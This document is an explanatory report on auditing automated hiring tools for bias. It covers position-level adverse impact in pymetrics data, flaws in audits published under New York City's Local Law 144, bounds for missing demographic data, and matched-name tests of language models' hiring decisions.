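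When all positions are pooled, pymetrics passes the 0.8 threshold for every group, and the selection rate for Black applicants is 0.90 of the rate for White applicants. When positions are tested separately, however, 82 of the 772 tested for Black applicants (10.6%) showed adverse impact against them after correction. Those 82 positions received more than a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Another 974 positions had too little racial data to test, so it is unknown how many of them would have shown adverse impact.

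The share of applications is much higher than the share of positions because the flagged positions were popular. They averaged nearly 490 applications from Black applicants, compared with fewer than 170 at the other testable positions. This difference arises partly because a test detects a gap more easily when more people apply. Some of the positions with fewer applicants may have equally large gaps that the test missed.

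Of the Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one position with adverse impact against them. Stanford HAI's summary of the study, written by the study's researchers, puts this figure at 26%, but that is the share of their applications that went to such positions. If the flagged positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the top group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

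Averaging results by occupation hid most of the adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only category in which any group's average fell below 0.8. It did so for both Black and Asian applicants, but the category had ten or fewer testable positions for each group.

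Gender alone made little difference, with adverse impact against women in 1.75% of the positions tested. The results were worse when race and gender were combined, as 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Some of the increase comes from the method, because dividing applicants into more groups tends to raise the top group's rate, which is the denominator of every ratio. But an audit that reported race and gender only separately would have missed how many Black women were affected.

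About 60% of applicants have no race on record. In 2021 pymetrics told Wilson and colleagues that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey, so refusals alone probably don't explain the missing data. Employers decide whether pymetrics may collect this information, and some may not have allowed it. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact because many positions could not be tested. They are probably right about the number of positions, but the ratios could be too high or too low if people who report their race score differently from people who don't. An auditor can calculate bounds on this error.

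The study also applies a US threshold, a ratio of 0.8, to a worldwide business. London was the most common city in the data, and only 16% of applicants are recorded as living in the United States, though more than half have no country on record. A ratio below 0.8 at a London bank is still worth investigating, but US discrimination law may not apply there.

### Why the vendor's checks missed the gaps

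The result is more troubling because pymetrics had tried to prevent it. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) states that it removes bias from every algorithm in advance and frequently checks its models once real applicants are using them. Wilson and colleagues examined the advance testing in the summer of 2020, in an audit that pymetrics paid for. Before releasing a model, pymetrics ran it on a test group, usually of more than 10,000 past players who had reported their race and gender, with equal proportions from each protected group. If the lowest group's pass rate was less than four-fifths of the highest group's, the model was not supposed to go into use. The auditors tried unsuccessfully to get a biased model through this test by manipulating the data about a client's employees.

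This finding is compatible with the later one. The test group came from pymetrics's whole database, whereas the applicants for a particular finance job are self-selected. A model could have a ratio of 0.85 in the test group and 0.75 among those applicants. According to the white paper, the applicant pool can strongly affect the results. The difference between the groups is a likely explanation but not an established one, because Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics had developed the models. Wilson and colleagues had agreed to leave deployed models out of their audit, so their conclusion covered only the test before release.

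Researchers at pymetrics had also published aggregate results from real applicants and found no differences that would prompt scrutiny under US law. The pooled figures in the 2026 study agree with theirs, so the two studies differ mainly in their unit of analysis. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the 2026 study, also attributes the difference to the earlier research covering far fewer positions, some of them overseas.

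New York City's guidance on its audit law may encourage the same mistake, because its worked example appears to merge a vendor's data from several employers into one set of ratios. An employer that relies on such an audit when buying a tool learns very little about the tool's adverse impact in the job it wants to fill. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact for each position, and the finance example shows why an employer should insist on it.

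### Rejection by every employer

Impact ratios also don't measure whether the same people are rejected everywhere they apply, which may happen when many employers buy their screening from the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues call this harm systemic rejection, and it can occur even when rejection rates don't differ between groups.

Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to three employers, and each employer's tool recommends 600 of them. If the three decisions are independent, all three tools reject 64 people (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%). If all three employers use one model and the same game results, all three reject the same 400 people. Each employer's own records show 600 recommendations out of 1,000 in both cases, and the impact ratios could be the same too, so an audit of one employer cannot detect the difference. The auditor needs records that link each applicant's results across employers,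 and usually only the vendor has those.

In the pymetrics data, a unique identifier links each applicant's records across positions. To estimate how often systemic rejection would occur by chance, Bommasani and colleagues multiplied together the rejection rates of the positions each person had applied to, then averaged the results. The observed rate was significantly higher than this baseline. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If every position had rejected the average 42% of its applicants independently, the figure would have been about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% (about 20 people) received none. The four-position figure is more reliable because it is based on more than 35,000 people. Most applicants (84%) applied to only one position, so their records can't be used to measure repeated rejection.

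In a few cases, companies used the same model (42 models were shared), so someone who applied to two of them could get the same score twice. More often, the models differed but used results from the same games. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused their results for later applications. If several models give similar weight to quick reactions, for example, someone who reacted slowly one afternoon may keep being rejected for most of a year.

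Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of applicants rejected by every employer in pymetrics's data may be distinctive of centralised screening. Weaker candidates could also explain this excess, since any set of competent employers would tend to reject them. In response, they cite an earlier experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of rejection by every company in that experiment closely matched the rate expected if companies decided independently.

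The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. This left out most of the differences in quality that would lead separate employers to reject the same people. Real applicants vary much more, so their rejections would probably cluster to some degree even in a market with many vendors, which makes independence a poor guide to such a market. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicant quality and that this affects their finding. Their study shows that rejections cluster among pymetrics's applicants, but not how much of the clustering comes from sharing a vendor.

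Their simulation provides some evidence against the idea that these applicants are unsuitable for everything. They asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models and obtained results for 939. At least 52 models recommended each of them. But nobody applies for every kind of job in every city, so the researchers also ran a more realistic version that limited each person to the models they had faced, plus any that shared an applicant with one of those. In that version, people needed to apply to about 25 positions to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. A recommendation also only gets an applicant into the pool that a recruiter considers.

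*Algorithmic Pluralism (2023)* argued that the EEOC should collect information on which candidates are rejected and how far the rejections are systemic. Reports on each employer's workforce can't supply this information because they are aggregated and anonymous. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' data. But the agencies' authority may not cover every case, since people who are rejected everywhere may have no protected characteristic in common.

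### Causes, job performance and people who never applied

A significant impact ratio shows that a gap exists but doesn't explain it. Bana told Smith that the study contains no causal evidence. She guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having players pop balloons, and a person who has been poor may be more cautious about losing what they have won. The choice of employees used to train the model could also matter. If a company's finance staff are mostly White, a model that looks for people who play as they do may favour White applicants. These explanations would need different fixes, such as dropping a game or changing the training group. To test the explanations, the auditor would need to alter the system or its inputs.

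The records also don't show whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Employers can observe how well their hires perform, but they have no performance data for the people they reject, who might have done just as well. Bana recommends letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage, whatever the tool recommends, and seeing how they fare. The employer has to hold extra interviews and may make some poor hires, but this is the most direct way to find out whether the tool is rejecting good candidates. Without such evidence, an auditor cannot judge whether the needs of the job justify a low ratio.

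Finally, decision records leave out people who never applied. Suppose 100 men and 100 women would apply for a job, and the system would recommend 50 of the men and 40 of the women. Then the employer rewrites its advertisement and puts off half of the women, strong and weak candidates alike. The system now recommends 20 of the remaining 50 women. Their selection rate is still 40% and the impact ratio is still 0.8, but half as many women go forward. The exception for discouraged applicants in the US guidelines covers this case. To detect it, the auditor has to look outside the decision records, for example by comparing the applicants with the people in the area who are qualified for the work.

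## Handling missing and unsuitable data

Decision records often don't show which group a person belongs to, and pymetrics has no race on record for most of its applicants. An auditor can leave these people out, guess their groups or work out how much they could change the result, and the choice can affect whether a tool appears to pass the four-fifths rule. The best evidence of what auditors do comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish audit results.

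### What Local Law 144 requires

The law bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023. The State Comptroller later found significant gaps in enforcement (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio for a tool that selects applicants or sorts them into classes. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and then each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above that median. The auditor then uses scoring rates instead of selection rates to calculate the impact ratio.

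The auditor calculates a ratio for men and women, for each racial and ethnic category in federal employment reports, and for each combination of the two. With seven racial and ethnic categories, that makes 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 ratios. The employer must post a summary on its website with the number of applicants, the rate and the ratio for each group, the source of the data, and the number of people whose group is unknown.

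Gerchick and colleagues call the median an unrealistic cutoff because employers set their own. As with pymetrics's tiers, groups that pass at equal rates when the cutoff is the median can pass at very different rates when it is higher.

An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the employer must still publish the group's size and rate, along with the auditor's reason for the exclusion. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) argue that the city should drop this rule because it omits the very people the law should protect. They work for Eticas, which sells bias audits. Their census figures put Native American and Pacific Islander New Yorkers far below 2%. Women of two or more races are also below the threshold, at 1.83%, although there are 129,450 of them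 in the city.

They are right about who is left out, but a ratio based on very few people would do little to protect those people either. In the first worked example in the city's rule, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, giving them a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

The main fault in the 2% rule is that it sets a percentage of applicants rather than a minimum number. The city's second example has 168 applicants, so four Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of the data and the auditor has to include them. Three of the four score above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate, 75%. If the fourth had too, the highest rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1 to 0.75 with no change in their own scores. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, even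 though that is more than enough people for a reliable estimate.

### Rules on pooled, test and inferred data

Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use. These can come from several employers, but an employer may rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the employers need not have used the tool for the same type of job. Pooled ratios can therefore hide disparities in individual positions. The rule also sets no minimum share of the records that must come from the employer itself.

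Test data means any data that did not come from the tool's use on real candidates. An auditor may use it when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase the city has not defined. The city sets no requirements for test data, but the published summary must include the data's source and the reason the auditor needed it. An employer with three years of adequate records cannot use test data. However, the city's guidance also gives this option to employers that don't collect demographic data, so a company that never asks applicants their race could publish an audit that includes no real applicants.

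The same guidance forbids auditors to impute or infer anyone's group, for example by guessing race from a surname. It lets them restrict the records to a region or period if they explain why. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that the data in some published audits did not come from New York, judging by the population figures. They would allow only records from the past 12 months of hiring relevant to the city. Those records would represent current applicants better, but they would include even fewer people from small groups. An auditor could report figures for both the past 12 months and a longer period.

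### What 116 published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits that employers, vendors and auditors posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and position. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not identify the type in the remaining 9%.

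In some audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator instead of the tool. About half of every group then scores above the median whatever the tool does, so in a large sample every ratio between groups is close to 1, and even a tool that rejected every woman would pass. Another audit used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group.

The problem with the historical data was duplication. An airline (JetBlue), a bank (Citizens), a drug company (Pfizer) and a retailer (Burlington) posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and many of the figures were identical. Gerchick and colleagues call such results "silent duplicates" and think they probably came from the same underlying analyses. The law allows pooling, so the duplicates may be legitimate. But a JetBlue applicant who reads JetBlue's report can't tell how many of the decisions in it were JetBlue's.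 The duplicates also mean that the 116 audits contain less independent evidence than 116 separate analyses would.

Some 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race or the combination of race and sex, not sex alone. Low ratios are less common than the 53% figure suggests, because each audit reports so many ratios. An earlier study of 13 reports, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, found that 96% of the ratios exceeded 0.8. If each of an audit's 23 ratios had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would have at least one that did. The ratios in an audit aren't independent, but the calculation shows that the two findings are compatible. The city's own example, which includes 17 Native American women, would count among the 53%.

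54% of the audits had a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. Most of these came from one auditor's method of combining data. In another case, the auditor seems to have chosen the comparison group only from groups above 2%. Excluding small groups in this way can change whether a tool passes. For example, if a tiny group has the highest rate, 0.60, and the auditor divides by the next highest, 0.50, a group with a rate of 0.42 gets a ratio of 0.84 instead of 0.70.

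Missing data was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no race or sex on record, and in several these applicants far outnumbered those with complete records. One auditor still declared that tools had "passed" in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which job the tool was for.

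### Bounds for missing data

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the applicants with no recorded group could change each ratio. Suppose a group has n known members, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants have no recorded group. The highest selection rate of any group is c.

1. The group's selection rate is lowest if all x unknown applicants belong to it and the tool rejected every one. The rate is then s ÷ (n + x).
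2. It is highest if all x belong to the group and the tool selected every one. The rate is then (s + x) ÷ (n + x).
3. Dividing each rate by c gives the lowest and highest impact ratios.

Suppose a tool selected 45 of a group's 100 known members, the group membership of another 50 applicants is unknown, and the comparison group's selection rate is 0.5. The reported ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9. If all 50 belong to the group and none were selected, the group's rate is 45/150, or 0.30, and the ratio is 0.6. If all 50 belong to the group and all were selected, the rate is 95/150, or 0.63, and the ratio is 1.27. A reported ratio well above 0.8 is therefore compatible with a serious disadvantage for this group, or for the comparison group, whose own ratio in the second case would be 0.5 ÷ 0.63, or 0.79.

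The auditor can often narrow these bounds, because the employer usually knows whom the tool selected even when it doesn't know their race. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the selection rate of people who did not disclose their group and suggest using it for this purpose. If the tool selected 20 of the 50 unknown applicants, the ratio is lowest when, of those 50, only the 30 it rejected belong to the group.

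However, the bounds assume that the comparison group's rate stays at 0.5, although some of the unknown applicants may belong to that group. The table shows how much these assumptions matter if the comparison group also has 100 known members.

| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any number belong to the group, outcomes unknown, comparison rate fixed | 0.60 | 1.27 |
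| Same, but the tool is known to have selected 20 of them | 0.69 | 1.08 |
| Same 20 selected, but the comparison group can gain members too | 0.59 | 1.41 |
| Exactly 25 belong to the group, outcomes unknown, comparison rate fixed | 0.72 | 1.12 |

In the third row, the ratio is lowest if the 30 rejected applicants belong to the group and the 20 selected applicants belong to the comparison group. It is then 45/130 divided by 70/120. The range appeared narrower when the outcomes were known mainly because the comparison group's rate was held fixed.

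### Which assumption an auditor can defend

Among audits that disclosed how many applicants' group was unknown, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 if all those applicants belonged to the group in question. The share dropped to 28% if they were assumed to be divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants.

The difference comes mostly from small groups. Suppose 1,000 applicants state their race and 200 do not, and two groups with 600 and 50 known members both have a reported ratio of 0.9. Under the extreme assumption, which counts all 200 unknown applicants in the group, the larger group's ratio could fall to 0.9 × 600/800, or 0.68, and the smaller group's to 0.9 × 50/250, or 0.18. Under the proportional assumption, the larger group gains 120 of the unknown applicants and the smaller group gains 10, so the lowest possible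 ratio is 0.75 for both. This assumption divides every group's reported ratio by the same number, which is 1 plus the number of unknown applicants per known applicant (1.2 in this example).

The calculation behind the 70% figure puts every unknown applicant into one group, then puts the same people into the next group for the next ratio. This extreme assumption can be true of only one group at a time, so the figure doesn't mean that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 at once.

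The worst-case assumption is still easier to defend than the proportional one, provided the auditor uses it to describe what the data cannot rule out. If even the lowest ratio is above 0.8 when the comparison rate is also allowed to vary, missing data cannot explain the pass. The proportional assumption is about who leaves the question blank. Gerchick and colleagues reviewed research on demographic data in employment and concluded that this assumption was unlikely to hold. An auditor who wants to rely on it needs evidence, such as answers from a follow-up survey of a random sample of the people who left the question blank.

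Most readers will find it more useful to know which missing values would change the conclusion. In the example, the reported ratio of 0.9 drops below 0.8 if 13 of the 50 applicants whose group is unknown are rejected members of the group and none of the others belong to it. If 25 of the 50 belong to the group, the ratio drops below 0.8 only if the tool selected fewer than 5 of them, a rate under 20%, compared with 45% for the known members. A reader who knows something about the applicants can judge whether either case is plausible, which is hard to do with a range of 0.6 to 1.27.

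### Self-report, inference and sensitivity analysis

The most direct way to fill in missing race and sex data is to ask applicants. People can report their own race and sex more accurately than an algorithm can infer them, but those who answer may have fared differently from those who don't. Suppose a tool selects half of the White applicants and 70 of the 200 Black applicants, so the ratio of Black to White selection rates is 0.7. If only 100 of the Black applicants state their race, and 50 of them were selected, the reported ratio is 1. An employer can probably get more answers by keeping the question on a separate form and promising that recruiters and the tool won't see it. A higher response rate leaves fewer applicants with missing data, but it doesn't show that those applicants are typical.

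Auditors can also infer missing race data from names and addresses. A common method takes the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial group, then adjusts those shares for the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood. This gives a probability for each group, and the auditor can assign the person to the most likely one. The method fills nearly every gap in the records, but its errors can raise or lower the impact ratio.

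A tool that selects 400 of 1,000 Black applicants and 600 of 1,000 White applicants has a true selection-rate ratio of 0.67. If the inference mislabels a random 30% of each group as the other, the selection rate is 46% for people labelled Black and 54% for those labelled White. The ratio rises to 0.85 and the tool appears to pass.

The mistakes are unlikely to be random, though. Suppose instead that the method mislabels only 200 people, all Black applicants who live in mostly White neighbourhoods, and that the tool selected 120 of them. The selection rate is then 35% for people labelled Black and 60% for people labelled White, and the ratio falls to 0.58. An auditor can compare the inferred labels with the self-reported ones, but this shows only how well the method works for people who answered the question. People who declined to state their race may also object to an auditor guessing it.

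Sensitivity analysis, which includes the bounds and turning points above, shows how much the conclusion depends on the missing data without filling any of it in. When a large share of the data is missing, the audit may not be able to reach a conclusion. Vendors will not like publishing that, but reporting it is more honest than reporting a "pass" based on a small minority of applicants. The auditor should use self-reported data for the main figures and always add the sensitivity analysis. Inference is at best a secondary check, to be used only where the law permits it and reported with its own error rates.

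### A nine-field disclosure standard

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) proposes nine disclosures for audits that compare several methods of making a model fairer and recommend one.

| Field | What the report should state | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Candidate methods | Every method the audit could have recommended | Taking a change in the list for a real effect |
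| 2. Selection rule | The criterion, the accuracy limit and the tie-breaker | Reading a recommendation without its rule |
| 3. Equivalent methods | Which methods make identical predictions | Taking a new name for a new model |
| 4. Rerun baseline | How often the result changes between runs with complete data | Blaming missing data for ordinary noise |
| 5. Availability | How much group data exists and how many people are unknown | Taking the data's completeness on trust |
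| 6. Pattern of missing data | Whether the loss is random and which groups it affects | Assuming that every group loses data equally |
| 7. Intersectional gaps | Gaps for combinations of race and sex, beside each alone | Missing a loss behind a gain |
| 8. Worst-group accuracy | The lowest accuracy in any group, beside the overall figure | Taking a loss for everyone for harm to one group |
| 9. Worst-off group | Which group it is and how often that changes | Treating a shifting group as a fixed one |

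To show why the fields matter, Tomar simulated an audit on US census survey data with four prediction tasks, including income and employment. The audit recommended either an ordinary model or one of four methods meant to make it fairer. Tomar then hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the four methods and checked whether the recommendation changed.

The audit's recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons when labels were hidden, but this is not strong evidence that missing labels disrupt an audit. When Tomar ran the audit twice with complete labels and different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random steps), the two recommendations differed 53.8% of the time. The comparison is uneven because a new seed also changed which people were in the sample, whereas hiding labels did not. Tomar acknowledges that a baseline with a fixed sample would be lower, so missing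 labels may still have some effect.

With no labels, the recommendation changed 60.2% of the time, apparently above the baseline. Two of the fairness methods needed labels and became identical to the ordinary model without them, so alphabetical order decided the ties. Counting identical models as one reduced the figure to 43.7%.

Another method sets a separate cutoff for each group to equalise error rates. In 94.2% of the cases where it narrowed a gap by race or sex, it widened the gap between combined groups or lowered the accuracy of the worst-off combined group. Only 1.7% of those cases met the audit's own limit on lost accuracy. Within that 1.7%, the method did one or both of these harms 61.7% of the time, too close to the 55.0% found between reruns of the ordinary model to count as a difference. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both for the population as a whole and for the worst-off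 combined group, which suggests that the method made the model worse for everyone. The method did change which group was worst off more often than reruns did, in 73.4% of the flagged cases against a baseline of 58.4%.

These results are a good reason to publish a baseline beside any rate. They are less useful for handling missing data in hiring records, because Tomar used the complete labels to measure outcomes. The experiment therefore cannot show how wrong an impact ratio becomes when nobody knows the applicants' race. Tomar also simulated the missing data, and has not yet tested the standard on the regulators and other readers it is meant to help.

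Several fields need adapting for an audit of a single hiring tool. The auditor has no candidate methods to list, but can list the cutoffs, periods and comparison groups considered. Repeating the arithmetic on the same records always gives the same answer, so a significance test must replace the rerun baseline. New York already requires audits to report the number of unknown applicants and the intersectional ratios. The sixth field would be the most valuable addition, because a reader learns little from a count of 50 unknown applicants without some indication of who they are and how many the tool selected.

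## Testing a system with matched inputs

In a matched-input test, the auditor writes applications that differ only in a marker of group membership, such as a name, and compares the system's answers. Because the auditor assigns the marker, the test doesn't require demographic records. If the system repeatedly recommends against an applicant named Jamal but in favor of an otherwise identical applicant named Greg, qualifications cannot be the reason. Records of real decisions rarely show whether qualifications explain a difference, because real applicants differ in many ways at once.

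### Résumé experiments

The method comes from studies of human employers. In the best-known one, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black ones, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

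The largest benchmark for human decisions is the experiment at 108 companies mentioned earlier, which Kline, Rose and Walters describe in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent 83,643 applications, usually eight to each entry-level job, and gave half of them distinctively Black names. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

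The 2.1-point gap is an average across companies whose gaps varied widely. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating while limiting the false discovery rate to 5%. Employers contacted men and women about equally often overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

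An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would probably notice, so Kline and colleagues gave each applicant a randomly chosen work history and relied on a large number of applications to even out the differences. An auditor testing software can submit the same application twice, changing only the name, which removes those differences and makes the test much cheaper.

### Building the test

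The auditor first chooses markers that indicate each applicant's group. These are usually names, and pronouns or titles such as Mr and Ms make an applicant's sex clearer. Each group needs many names, because a difference between one Emily and one Lakisha may reflect only those two names. The auditor then checks that the system infers the intended group from the markers. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, asked models to state each invented applicant's race and sex, and the answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

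The applications should resemble those the system normally receives, and the auditor should submit them with the company's own prompt and job advertisement. Many should be from borderline candidates, because the test can't detect a difference with applicants the system would accept under any name. If the system ranks several applicants together, the auditor also needs to vary their order. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found that being listed first improved an applicant's rank by about as much as the largest effect of race or sex in the same test.

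Next, the auditor rewords the prompt in several ways to see whether the result depends on one phrasing. Gaebler and colleagues had a model translate their prompt into another language and back, which changed many of the words but kept the task.

The auditor also has to run each application more than once, because a single changed answer may have nothing to do with the name. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) found that three commercial models returned the same score for an identical application only 35% to 56% of the time.

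The spread between groups has to be compared with the spread between the same number of repeat runs under one name. Morla and colleagues at first compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two repeat runs, and took the ratio of about 2.4 for a substantial disparity. But the range of six random draws is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two, so a system with no disparity would have produced nearly the same ratio.

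### Sample size and pairing

Suppose the hiring company's system recommends about half of all applicants, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a gap of 2 percentage points, roughly the one that Kline and colleagues found. If the two groups' applications are unrelated, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With rates of 51% and 49%, n is about 9,800, or nearly 20,000 applications in total. Detecting a gap half that size would take four times as many.

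The number is so large because applicants' qualifications affect their chances far more than 2 points, and this variation can hide the gap. Pairing removes it by comparing each application with itself. Only discordant pairs, in which the two versions get different answers, then carry information about the gap:

number of pairs ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of discordant pairs ÷ gap²

When Gao and colleagues tested the model GPT-3.5-turbo, 5.8% of the pairs were discordant. At that rate, an auditor needs about 1,140 pairs, or 2,280 applications. If 20% of pairs were discordant, the auditor would need about 3,900 pairs, and at 50%, pairing would not reduce the number of applications required. The auditor can estimate the rate with a small pilot. Putting new names on the same résumé doesn't create new cases, because ten versions of one résumé mostly show how the system treats that résumé.

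The usual significance test for pairs is McNemar's:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named version gets a yes, and c is the number in which only the Black-named version does. For GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, out of 24,024 pairs. The gap is 510 ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, and χ² is about 186, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

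The auditor should publish b and c as well as the gap. In the earlier example of a system that rejects ten women and accepts ten others because of their sex, b equals c and the gap is zero. The auditor could still detect the problem if changing the name produced many more discordant pairs than repeating runs under the same name.

Vohra and Ravikiran found that a test's inputs can easily end up unmatched. In an extra run with reworded instructions, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 on a five-point scale, and those with White names averaged 3.43. The schedule had accidentally assigned the Black names to weaker applications. When the researchers compared versions of the same applications, the effect of the rewording almost disappeared.

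### Results for language models

Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, covering two sexes and four racial groups. Eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several from Anthropic and Mistral, rated the applicants from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. The pattern persisted in further runs with GPT-3.5 when the researchers removed the interview transcripts or told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines.

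*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows that adding realistic details to a prompt can widen the gaps between groups. Karvonen and Marks asked models for yes-or-no interview decisions on real IT résumés, always with an instruction not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, the gaps were about 2 points or less. When they added Meta's name, location and description of its culture, the gap for one Mistral model rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

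Asking these last three models to reason before answering removed the gap. A gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates, but the researchers ran that test on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Across their experiments, Karvonen and Marks found differences of up to 12 points, always favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. They also read Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning for 63 résumés where changing the applicant's apparent group had changed its decision. None of the reasoning mentioned race or sex, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed the gap.

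Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on entry-level jobs at large US companies. The table gives the gap in callback rates, in percentage points, for five of the models.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

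GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by almost exactly as much as the human employers had. Every later model either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by as much as 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how developers train models after the initial stage reversed the gap. That is plausible, but the comparison includes only one earlier model, and Gaebler and colleagues found that a version of that model rated Black teachers higher than White ones.

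Tests of newer models have found smaller differences. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five of them, including Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race or sex was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for White applicants, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher.

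Other 2026 studies do report gaps. Morla and colleagues found that White men's names scored lowest in the hiring results that remained significant after correction, where the highest and lowest groups differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women when judging Japanese-language résumés for Japanese companies, and that instructing the models to be fair did not remove the effect.

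### Why results change or reverse

The direction of a measured difference can depend on what the auditor asks the model to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five older models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. All five gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The name was not the only difference, since the male versions contained words such as "decisive" and the female versions contained words such as "empathetic". When the researchers used identical wording for both sexes, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

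*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred women when choosing among candidates but gave them lower salaries. A company that uses one system for both decisions could therefore favour women for interviews and men for pay, so the auditor has to test both outputs.

Lukk proposed a broader explanation for the conflicting results: the direction of bias can depend on the format of the question. In a test of 14 models on requests for financial aid, the models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some minority groups when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it. Format clearly matters in some settings, but it can't explain all the disagreement, because studies in which models rated one applicant at a time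 have also reached opposite conclusions.

The wording of the job advertisement can also change which group a model favours. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language led some downloadable models to favour non-White candidates, while language about "cultural fit" led to penalties for non-White candidates. However, Karvonen and Marks found gaps of similar size after removing the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description, so those phrases did not cause the gaps in their study.

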